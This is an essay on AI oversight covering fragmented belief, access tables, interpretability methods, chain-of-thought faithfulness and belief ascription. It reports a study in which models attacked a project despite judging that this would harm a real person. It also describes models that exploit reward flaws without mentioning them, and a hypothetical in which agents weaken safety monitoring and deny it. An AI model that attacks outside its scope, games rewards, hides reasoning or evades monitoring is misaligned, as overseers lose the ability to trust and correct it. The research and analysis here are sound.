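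Mythos 5 had written that the project's maintainer was a simulated person in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this mattered. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, or asked it about the situation.

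After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued with the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. Only Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack, and it may have suspected that the researchers were testing it.

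The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in the models Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

We know what Mythos 5 said about attacking a real person only from runs in which someone asked. The question may have prompted it to consider something it wouldn't have otherwise, so we can't conclude from its answers that it already knew. In many of the runs in which models attacked, their written reasoning never mentioned real-world harm.

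The model wasn't simply ignoring the summary, because when the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. An instruction in the summary usually affected what it did, while the information that the target was real did not.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. It often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They also think its safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the training details needed to check this. Both explanations fit a model that could use a piece of information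 to answer questions but didn't use it to decide what to do.

### Fragmented belief

Philosophers have noticed the same pattern in people. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he used to believe Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true. Lewis said his beliefs were fragmented, so that the whole body of them "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

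Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, describes how such a person might behave. When someone asks him the way to the North Pole, he points across the road if he is on Nassau Street and along the track if he is on the train. He acts sensibly on one map in the street and on another on the train. He never acts like someone with a single contradictory set of beliefs, who thinks that Princeton has an impossible layout. Egan concludes that we should describe him as having an atlas instead of a single map.

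Fragments don't have to contradict each other. Egan describes a friend who was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house. The friend decided to check his email instead and went upstairs to turn on the computer. He knew that the power was off and that computers need power, but he hadn't put the two facts together, and he was embarrassed when he flipped the switch.

Two fragments can also be active at once. Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea alongside Lewis, imagined a shrewd chess player who can't explain his own strategy. In Egan's version, the player gives his friends sincere but terrible advice while winning his own game.

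Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose a way to represent such states. One of their examples is a human version of the reversal curse. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. If we say Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he can answer neither.

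Elga and Rayo replace the yes-or-no answer with an access table. Each row pairs a condition, such as a question or a task, with the information immediately available to the person in that condition. She should act in the way that best satisfies her desires given that information. The table doesn't specify how her mind stores anything. They borrow a comparison with a bookseller, whose customers may care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it was already in the warehouse or printed to order. A model that works out a fact as soon as someone asks about it therefore has the fact available for that question, even if no record of it existed beforehand.

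### An access table for the supply contract

Suppose the bed maker also asks its model for a cover letter explaining how renewal works. Under the contract, notice is due by 1 September and the supplier announces its prices on 1 October. But most cover letters in the model's training text describe contracts in which the buyer sees the prices before notice is due. The model writes as though the announcement were on 1 August, and advises the firm to wait for the prices before deciding. We ask the model four questions and record which dates it has available for each.

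| Question | Deadline for notice | Price announcement |
|---|---|---|
| When must the firm give notice? | 1 September | Nothing |
| When does the supplier announce its prices? | Nothing | 1 October |
| Are these two clauses together bad for the buyer? | 1 September | 1 October |
| What should the cover letter say about renewal? | 1 September | 1 August |

The model can state the true date of the announcement and recognize the trap, but neither ability helps it write the letter. An overseer has to decide whether to approve the letter. To apply the parity standard, we have to say which part of the table counts as what the model knows.

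### Pooling the rows

We could count everything that appears in any row as known. This is close to Shah and colleagues' "all information contained in the system". Lewis tentatively accepted a similar rule for knowledge, that a person knows something if any one of her compartments does. Elga and Rayo reject the equivalent rule for belief.

The pooled list gives both 1 October and 1 August as the date when the supplier announces its prices. Since there is only one announcement, no possible situation fits the list. Under the possible-situations definition of knowledge, the model then knows every proposition, because no situation is left in which one could be false. It knows both that the letter is accurate and that the letter is misleading. An overseer with the same knowledge has no basis for approving or rejecting the letter.

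If we treat the pool as a plain list and draw no conclusions from the contradiction, we still can't tell which date the model uses for which purpose. A second model with the two dates swapped would write a correct letter and give the wrong date when asked, but its pool would be identical. Elga and Rayo make this point with two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps the police artist draw a beardless man, while the other does the reverse. "Believes that he had a beard and believes that he didn't" describes both witnesses equally well, so we can't use it to predict what either will do.

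Pooling is no better for assigning blame. The first model's letter looks like a lie because its pool contains the true date. By the same reasoning, the second model's correct letter also looks like a lie, because its pool contains 1 August.

The pool is still useful as a list of claims to check. The overseer can look up page 88, find that the announcement is on 1 October and reject the letter. She would then know that the letter was wrong, but not whether the model had set out to mislead its client.

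### Using only the active row

If we count only the information that guided the letter, we can predict and explain the letter very well. If notice is due on 1 September and prices come out on 1 August, waiting for the prices is good advice. But an overseer who knew only this would approve the letter and make the same mistake as the model.

This reading also excuses too much. It makes the letter an honest mistake, along with anything else a model does while the information that should have stopped it is available only for answering questions. If Mythos 5's information that its target was real never reached the part of the system that chose its actions, the attack was an honest mistake too. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a practical version of the problem, in which Anthropic's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour in a similar incident at the company, because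 the model's faulty reasoning would have seemed to justify it. A monitor that relies on the reasoning behind an action can miss whatever that reasoning leaves out.

There may also be no single active row. Like the chess player, a model could use one body of information to choose its actions and another to explain them.

### Using the whole table

An overseer who knew the whole table would expect the model to answer questions about the dates correctly and to get the letter wrong. She would also know how to prevent the mistake by asking, before the letter goes out, whether the two clauses are bad for the buyer. A debater that criticised the letter would in effect be asking that question.

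The table also lets us judge blame more accurately. A deceptive model would have 1 October available while writing the letter and would write 1 August anyway. An ignorant model would not have 1 October in any row. The bed maker's model is more like a solicitor who knows both dates but writes the letter out of habit, and most clients would call that solicitor careless. Egan notes that philosophers haven't settled whether failing to use the right information is a failure of rationality, and they have written little on how to evaluate fragmented believers. Even without an answer, an overseer can see that carelessness and deceit need different remedies.

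I think the whole table is the best reading of the parity standard, but it is also the hardest to apply. The most important entry is the one for the output itself, and the overseer can't determine it from the output alone. A letter that says 1 August could come from a model that had only that date available or from one that was lying. To find out which, the overseer would need some of the methods from earlier sections, such as a probe that reads the date while the model is writing, and those methods are themselves open to doubt.

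Someone also has to choose how finely to divide the rows. If every slightly different prompt gets its own row, the table lists everything the model would do without explaining any of it, but if the rows are too broad, they hide real differences. Elga and Rayo recommend rows fine enough to account for as much of the behaviour as possible and coarse enough to keep the description systematic. This choice can matter in practice. In the Mythos 5 study, "Would this harm a real person?" and "Is the maintainer real?" sound like the same question, but for some models only the first revealed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. An overseer who gave both questions one row could have missed that gap.

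Elga and Rayo leave open whether each person has one objectively correct table or whether a table is just a model that we judge by its usefulness. If it is just a model, two overseers could draw up different tables that predict the same network's behaviour equally well. They might then disagree about whether the true date was available for the letter without either being mistaken.

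## Whether an output has determinate reasons

An overseer with the whole access table for the supply contract would know which dates the model had available as it drafted each part. The parity standard also requires her to understand all the reasons behind the draft, and she may not be able to learn those from the table. The model could have had both dates available at page 31 and still have written the clause for a reason unrelated to dates.

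Donald Davidson made a similar point about people in 1963. Someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose Maria likes to save money, and the coast road to work avoids a toll, but today she takes it because she wants to see the sea. Davidson held that the reason she acts on is the one that causes her to act. To apply this to a network, we have to find out what caused its output.

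### Four things called a reason

We could give four kinds of answer to why the bed maker's model wrote the renewal clause. One is that the model was trained on contracts written by suppliers' lawyers. Another describes the mechanism, which is the activations at page 31 and the steps that turned them into those words. The third is the reason the model stated, which was "standard renewal clause". The fourth gives considerations that would justify the clause whether or not they influenced anything. For example, early notice lets the supplier reserve steel for the next term, which might lower the price.

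The stated reason is definite because it is a piece of text, but a capable model could probably invent ten justifications for either version of the clause. The influence of training is definite in outline but harder to assign to particular documents. If we removed one supplier's contract from the training text, the model would probably write the same clause, but if we removed every contract, it might not be able to draft one at all.

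Shah and colleagues count both bad training inputs and flawed cognition as intrinsic reasons, and they concede that the two may not separate cleanly. They define flawed cognition as coming from causes other than bad inputs, such as a training method's tendency to favour some solutions over others. In one of their scenarios, developers reward an AI for each code change they deploy, including changes with subtle faults, and the AI acquires the goal of getting changes deployed instead of writing good code. The paper lists the reward as a bad input and the goal as flawed cognition, although the reward helped to produce the goal.

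Listing both the training and the mechanism as reasons for an output is a little like saying that a window broke because a boy threw a ball and because the ball hit the glass. It does no harm if the overseer learns the whole chain of causes. It would be more serious if there were no single correct account of the mechanism, since the mechanism connects the training to the output.

### Activation patching

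Researchers study mechanisms mainly by intervening on them. In activation patching, they copy some of a network's activations from one run into another and see how the output changes. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses an example from addition. Many people add 27 and 64 by adding 7 and 4, writing down 1, and carrying 1 to the tens column. Suppose we think a network does this too, and that certain activations record whether to carry.

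We first run the network on 27 + 64 and check that it answers 91. We then run it on 18 + 11, which involves no carrying, and save the activations that we suspect record the carry. Finally, we run it on 27 + 64 again, replace those activations with the saved ones, and let it compute the rest as usual. If they do record the carry, the network should answer 81, as if there were nothing to carry.

The second sum has to differ from the first in whether it involves a carry. If we had taken the activations from 18 + 19, which also has one, the answer should have stayed at 91 even if we had found the right place. A patch therefore tests whether a particular difference between two inputs affects the output.

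We could do the same with the supply contract. We would save the activations at the notice deadline in a run where it is 1 December, copy them into a run where it is 1 September, and let the model write page 88. If the date of the price announcement changed, the model was using something in those activations to choose the date.

### When other components compensate

A simpler intervention, called ablation, is to remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average. A component may have been a reason for the model's output even if ablating it leaves that output unchanged.

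*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers during factual recall, another attention layer increased its effect. Suppose layer A adds 5 points to the score for "Paris" and layer B adds 1. Without A, B adds 4. Removing A therefore lowers the total only from 6 to 4, so A seems to have contributed 2 points, although it supplied 5. The paper raises the question of whether to attribute the output to the layer that has the effect in the intact network or to the parts that compensate when that layer is removed.

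Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) from models of several families and sizes and found such compensation. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect. They traced part of it to a step near the end of the network that rescales activations, and part to small sets of neurons. Researchers took this as evidence that self-repair had no single explanation.

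Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the researchers varied the strength of their signal, which they call λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it is what the opposite statement would have produced. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line:

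contribution = own + γ × λ,

where "own" and γ are constants for that component. Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes −2, so it opposes the verdict. If we neutralise the core signal, it contributes 1. Someone who measured it only before and after an ablation would conclude that it had stepped in to help. But it followed the same rule throughout, and the ablation only removed the signal that it had been opposing.

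Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of a component's range. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and one word of output, and they chose components whose effect on words like "true" and "false" was easy to read from the weights. Other kinds of self-repair may therefore work differently.

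If they are right, self-repair threatens determinate reasons less than it first appeared to. The network would have a fixed set of influences, some of which oppose each other, rather than a spare reason that it switches to when it loses the first one. An ablation would give a misleading measurement of those influences.

Dividing responsibility among causes can still be a problem. The trap in the supply contract depends on two dates, and changing either one could remove it. By one measure, each date is therefore responsible for the whole trap, and the shares add up to 200%. We can choose a rule that makes them add up to 100%, but an overseer who knows that the trap needs both dates gains nothing from knowing that each is half responsible.

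### Many explanations of one small network

A more troubling result comes from a network small enough for researchers to check every possible explanation of a certain kind. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true.

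They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else deleted, and found 85 that were always right. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in a way that matched its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 interpretations that fitted perfectly, which makes about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

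They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under patching. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the search found a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on more logical functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. Language models have to do a huge number of tasks, so the problem may be less severe for them, but nobody can count their circuits to check.

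The count of 85 circuits probably overstates the disagreement. The network has only 18 connections between neurons, so many of the circuits must overlap heavily. Also, a circuit that can produce the output alone needn't be the part that produces it in the intact network. If a company has two accountants who could each do the payroll, this doesn't make it indeterminate which of them did it last month.

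The interpretations are harder to dismiss, because they can disagree about the same neurons with the same activations. The problem also isn't limited to circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there can be several ways to match the variables of a detailed model to those of a simpler description of it, even when both are fixed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between the two under every corresponding intervention may not be enough to determine where the network represents each variable.

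Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation of a network if the ones we have let us predict and control it. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. An overseer could often accept more than one explanation too. But suppose two accounts of page 31 fit equally well, and only one contains a step that represents the client's interests and then ignores them. The overseer would want to know which account is right, because the one with that step describes a betrayal rather than a habit.

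### Matching any network to any algorithm

The patching test becomes even more permissive if we let researchers choose freely how to read the activations. A variable such as "carry the 1" may not correspond to particular neurons, so researchers usually look for an alignment map, a reversible function φ that translates the activations into new coordinates. One coordinate is supposed to hold the variable. To patch it, they translate the activations from both runs, replace that coordinate in the first run with its value from the second, and translate back:

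patched activations = φ⁻¹(φ(first run), with one coordinate taken from φ(second run)).

If the network's answers then match those of an algorithm with the same variable changed, they say that the network implements the algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map φ can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it, under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has, for each possible answer, some activations that would lead to it. The activations then identify the input, so a complicated enough φ can work out what the algorithm would answer after each swap and choose activations that produce that answer. In that case φ is computing the algorithm's answer itself, just as the probe computes the difference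 between the two dates itself.

They also tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a sufficiently complex map, language models matched the algorithm in 100% of the tests even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. A match found with such a map is therefore no evidence of why a trained model gave its answer.

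Researchers have three main replies, each of which helps somewhat. The first is to restrict the maps, usually to linear ones. In the experiment with names, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, as we would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model used but stored non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do store information non-linearly, so the restriction might exclude some real mechanisms.

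We could also prefer simpler explanations. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, so the complexity of the map we need is evidence about the network. But they know of no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that we should reject a completely different account just because it uses one more neuron.

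The third reply, which seems the strongest, is to require that an explanation work on cases that weren't used to find it. The complex maps failed when the names in the test sentences were different from those used to fit the maps. The theorem guarantees only that some map exists, not that we could learn it from limited data or that it would generalise.

Even linear maps that do well on new cases can mislead. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but affects nothing else. The model also has a direction in its activations that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can link the neuron to this direction, so that patching in "woman" makes the model write "The man next to the counter are". The model would then seem to contain a rule that women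 take plural verbs, though it never uses such a rule.

They found such features in real models, including one for carrying in Llama 3.1 8B. Patching it changed the tens digit as expected under the school method. But when they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The carry feature could control the answer without being needed for it. They add that other components might have compensated for the removal, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model didn't use the feature.

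A successful patch can create a connection that the network doesn't normally use, and an unsuccessful removal can miss one that it does. If both tests agree and the result holds for new inputs, we have fairly good reason to think we have found the mechanism. What counts as a match still depends on which maps we allow, just as extractable information depended on the class of readers. The tiny XOR networks are closer to having no fact of the matter, because many different accounts met the criteria the researchers had set for a good one.

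### Stated and computed reasons

Asking the model for its reasons avoids the choice of map, but the answer may describe a different computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, while another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

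The school method correctly justifies the answer, 95, but the network didn't use it. The model presumably learned to add by getting sums right, and learned to explain addition from people's written explanations of it. The mismatch matters little for arithmetic because we can check the sum ourselves. It matters more for a contract, where a model could have learned to explain renewal clauses from textbooks and to write them from suppliers' drafts.

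A reasoning model writes its chain of thought before it answers, rather than explaining the answer afterward. To test whether the chain of thought gives the model's real reasons, researchers ask a question twice, once with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in over 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

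These are clear cases of determinate reasons. The researchers compared outputs with and without a single hint and changed nothing else, so whether the hint made a difference has an answer that doesn't depend on how we read the activations. If it did, the model's account either mentions that influence or leaves it out.

Later work suggests that the rates vary widely. *Lie to Me*, a March 2026 study of reasoning models, cites a comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than models that don't reason at length, though the comparison tested only hints that appealed to the user's opinion. It also cites other researchers who distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how far someone reading the chain of thought can follow what matters. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, and monitorability differs sharply between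 model families.

Models can also give unfaithful accounts when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases where a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed. At least one of the arguments must be bad, and a tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than either argument does. Reasoning models did this less than others, but every group did it to some extent.

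*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) mentions in its review of earlier work that these tests are limited because they compare outputs with other outputs and don't examine what happens inside the model. In another kind of test, which comes closer to the mechanism, researchers cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model was relying on the text at that point, so the written step is part of the computation as well as a description of it.

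Even a company that owns a model may not be able to explain the model's actions. Suppose a company's agents take routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denies having done so. The company suspects the agents were only being too persistent, but it can't find an explanation for everything they did.

This wouldn't show that the agents had no determinate reasons, since an explanation can exist before anyone finds it. Persistence and a wish to escape oversight would both explain the behaviour, but they predict different behaviour in other situations. An agent that is only persistent should leave the monitoring alone when it doesn't interfere with the task. If an agent weakened the monitoring even then, persistence would be a poor explanation. The agents may also have had no settled tendency of either kind, and their behaviour may have depended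 on small details of each case.

### Reasons with no short statement

So far we have assumed that a reason is something we could write down once we found it. Smith and colleagues question this with their chess program, which plays discovered attacks without representing them. If we ask why it moved its bishop, "to uncover an attack by the rook" is a useful answer because it helps an opponent predict the program's style. But the program only examined many sequences of moves and chose the one with the highest score.

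They also describe a more extreme case, in which a model looks up every response in an enormous table. We might call some of its responses lies, but nothing in the table would mark them as such, so a probe trained on some of them couldn't learn to detect the others. The mechanism behind each response would be trivial, and any interesting explanation of the response would be about how somebody filled the table. Nobody could build such a table, because storing GPT-3's responses to every possible input would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

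Smith and colleagues don't think language models are very likely to work exactly like the chess program. They suggest that a model that reasons in its activations instead of text might do something similar, but say this is hard to predict without such models to study. The question would become more important if models moved more of their reasoning out of text, as safety researchers suspected OpenAI's Astra of doing.

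In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues also say that oversight should take account of reasons that are hard to put into words, such as statistical patterns in a large body of data. But they don't explain what it would mean for an overseer to understand such a reason.

Suppose the bed maker also uses a model to predict whether its supplier will deliver on time. The model combines 10,000 weak signals, each moving the log-odds of a late delivery up or down by 0.001. If 6,000 point to a late delivery and 4,000 point the other way, the log-odds are 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, which is a probability of about 88%. Removing any one signal changes the probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point, so no single signal makes a noticeable difference.

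This prediction is determinate, because we can list every signal and say exactly how much it contributed. The same is true of the chess program, whose search we could record in full. A reason can therefore be definite without having a short statement, so an overseer's inability to summarise it doesn't show that it doesn't exist.

"Understanding all the reasons" could mean having the complete record. The ideal overseer in the parity standard has unlimited time to reflect, so she could read all 10,000 signals or every line of the chess program's search. A real overseer would be unable to use that record, so having it would be little better than having the network's weights on a disk.

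It could also mean being able to give a short, roughly correct description, such as "the supplier has been short of staff" or "the program favors discovered attacks". Such descriptions are useful, but what they leave out might be what matters. A summary of the delivery prediction could be 95% accurate and still omit 500 signals that together amount to a prejudice against suppliers from one country.

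A third possibility is that the overseer understands the reasons for an output well enough if she can predict how it would have differed under the changes that matter to her judgment. For example, she might ask whether the delivery prediction would differ for the same supplier in another country. She can find out by changing the country, along with any signals that merely stand in for it, and running the model again. She doesn't need to name the pattern or list the signals.

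This makes many disputes about mechanisms less urgent. If two accounts of how the XOR network works predict different outputs for the same input, we can rule out at least one by running the network. We could also test explanations of the renewal clause by having the model draft the same contract many times, sometimes for the buyer and sometimes for the supplier, keeping everything else fixed. If the early deadline appeared equally often in both sets of drafts, habit would be a better explanation than a judgment about which terms suited the client. If it appeared mainly when the supplier was the client, the model would be responding to whose interests it served, and the deadline's appearance in the bed maker's draft would need some other explanation.

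But the overseer has to decide which changes matter, and she may not think of the right one. Page 31 gives her no reason to ask what would happen if the supplier announced its prices a month earlier. The system she is overseeing might be much better at identifying the questions that would reveal a problem, and in a debate its opponent would have an incentive to raise them. For the two dates, the opponent could do this by quoting two pages. It is less clear what the opponent could quote if the problem were spread over 500 weak signals, none of which looked wrong by itself.

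## Whether the standard needs a single set of beliefs

An overseer can reject the supply contract without deciding whether the model knew about the trap. She only has to see that the firm must give notice before it learns the new prices. If most decisions are like this one, overseers might be able to meet the parity standard without a single correct list of the model's beliefs.

Christiano has argued for a standard of this kind. In 2016 he considered an overseer who trains an AI to produce original work. The AI might copy from an obscure book, and even an overseer cleverer than the AI could miss this, because she would have to search every book while the AI needs to know only the one it copied. Informed oversight would give her whatever the AI knows about how good its output is.

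He later gave a short argument that this would be enough. Suppose the overseer rewards each action according to how well she expects it to turn out, and training produces an AI that picks the action with the highest reward. If the AI picks plan A over plan B, the overseer expects A to turn out better. If we trust her expectations over our own and over the AI's, we should expect A to turn out better too. This assumes that the AI keeps choosing the same way after training. The argument depends on whether we trust the overseer more than the AI, which we may be able to decide without knowing exactly what the AI believes.

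### Matching every reasonable ascription

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano lists several procedures for ascribing beliefs to a program. We can ask the program questions, or work out how its output depends on the facts. We can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it thinks a pawn is worth three turns. We can also ascribe beliefs to part of a program. The part that arranges data in memory, for instance, might have beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data.

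He expects these procedures to disagree, even about people, and doesn't claim that there is a unique answer to what a person "really" believes. He wants the overseer to do at least as well as the beliefs that each reasonable procedure ascribes to the AI. He calls an overseer ascription universal if it can do this for any AI up to some level of complexity. The overseer could be a person with AI assistants, or a whole debate. We find out what the overseer believes by asking it, which is reasonable only if we have designed it to answer honestly in our language.

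We might take "at least as well" to mean that the overseer is more accurate on every question, but nobody could achieve that. Learning something true can make a person less accurate. If a doctor learns that a patient has a cough, she will think flu more likely, even if he doesn't have it. Christiano therefore compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of an observer. The overseer's beliefs E₁ dominate the beliefs E₂ that some procedure ascribes to the AI if

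E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitable property Φ.

X could be 1 if a river floods tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. E₁ and E₂ each give an expected value for every such quantity, so E₁[X] is the overseer's probability of a flood. E, without a number, stands for the observer's own expectations, and we can take the observer to be ourselves. Φ is something we might learn about the two sets of beliefs, such as that the overseer gives a flood 50% and the AI gives it 80%. (Christiano requires Φ to be simple to define, and adds a technical condition that helps to avoid paradoxes when X concerns the beliefs themselves.)

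The left side is what we would expect X to be after learning Φ, and the right side is what we would expect the overseer's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, learning more about what the overseer and the AI believe never gives us a reason to move from the overseer's estimate towards the AI's.

### A forecaster with two sets of answers

Christiano mentions a bilingual system that answers differently in English and Spanish, and to which we could ascribe two sets of beliefs. Suppose such a system forecasts floods. Its English answers depend on an upstream gauge, and its Spanish answers on rainfall records. In either language, it gives the probability of a flood as either 80% or 20%. It answers 80% before four out of five floods and 20% before four out of five dry days. The errors in the two languages are independent, and floods happen on half of all days.

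If both answers are 80%, the odds of a flood are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the answers differ, they cancel out and leave 50%. The table compares what we would expect with the estimates of three possible overseers.

| English answer | Spanish answer | What we would expect | Overseer who uses only English | Overseer who averages | Overseer who combines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
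| 80% | 80% | 94% | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 20% | 20% | 6% |

The overseer who uses only English dominates the English beliefs, because she has copied them, but not the Spanish ones. If we learned that she said 80% and the Spanish answer was 20%, we would put the probability of a flood at 50%. The overseer who averages fails whenever the two answers agree. Only the overseer who combines the evidence dominates both sets of beliefs, and she doesn't need to decide which set the system really holds.

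She will still sometimes be less accurate than the system. If the system gives an 80% chance of rain in English and 20% in Spanish, and the day turns out dry, the Spanish answer was closer to the truth than her 50%. The definition allows this because nobody could have known in advance which answer to trust.

Dominance compares the overseer with each row of an access table separately, so it also avoids the contradictions that come from pooling the rows. If she reads the date of the price announcement on page 88, she does at least as well as any row on that question.

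### What counts as reasonable, and to whom

The definition doesn't require one true set of beliefs, but it needs a way to distinguish reasonable procedures from unreasonable ones. Christiano calls that distinction the biggest source of informality in his proposal. His rough test is that the procedure shouldn't do the hard work itself.

One reader objected that we can't infer the beliefs of an imperfectly rational system from its outputs without assuming how it is irrational, and that if we add such assumptions, we are prescribing beliefs to the system rather than discovering them. Answering a similar question, Christiano said he doesn't assume there is any fact about what a system believes. He would even allow a procedure that ascribes to an adding program a belief about which operations please God. We have no reason to trust that belief, so it makes the program no harder to dominate. A system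 is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

This answer works for silly ascriptions but not for very powerful ones. If factoring a stored RSA-2048 modulus counts as a reasonable procedure, the overseer has to factor it too. Christiano raises a less extreme case, a program that simulates every atom in a room containing two people. Whether the program believes anything about those people depends on how much computation we allow for getting from atoms to people. The definition therefore needs a limit on the procedure's computation, much like the limit we needed for extractable information.

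Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, raised a different problem in *nuances with ascription universality*. If we replace a deceptive AI with a lookup table of everything it would have written, the table gives the same harmful answers, but a procedure that examines only the table's internal workings may find no hidden beliefs. Hubinger suggests also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create the table. This supports the decision by Shah and colleagues to include the training process in what an AI knows. But Hubinger points out that the overseer would then need to understand the training process as well as the finished network.

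The result also depends on the observer. Suppose Rosa believes that somebody made up the rainfall records. When both answers are 80%, she puts the probability of a flood at 80%, while the overseer who combines them puts it at 94%. That overseer dominates the English beliefs from our viewpoint but not from Rosa's. Christiano accepts this consequence, saying that Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, and that users with different beliefs might disagree.

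More strangely, the overseer has to know everything the observer knows. If we think of a number between 1 and 10, an overseer would have to read our minds to meet the condition for that number. One reader suggested a weaker condition, but Christiano found that it had the same problem. To see why, suppose the overseer knows that one crate weighs 10 kg and another weighs 20 kg, but only we know which of them went to a hospital. She estimates that the hospital's crate weighs 15 kg. If we learn what she believes about each crate, we can improve on her estimate, although she lacks only a fact that we already had.

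Christiano hopes that a better definition, perhaps based on justified belief, will remove the dependence on an observer. Until then, we could judge an AI from the viewpoint of somebody who knows less than we do. He thinks we should be fairly happy to learn that somebody who knew little chemistry would expect good results from an AI, even though it might cause a disaster that any chemist would foresee. This standard is hard to accept for an AI that designs compounds.

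The overseer doesn't have to understand the AI's whole mechanism, so the demand is weaker in this respect than it may sound. Christiano thinks that linear regression, which fits a line to data, probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, although working out the same line by hand would be much harder. He also describes a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large grid of numbers according to a strange mathematical rule. The overseer can learn to trust the rule from its record, without a proof that it works. But if the other numbers in the grid also carry information about the world, she has to work out what they refer to. This is the translation problem again, and Christiano calls it the hard part.

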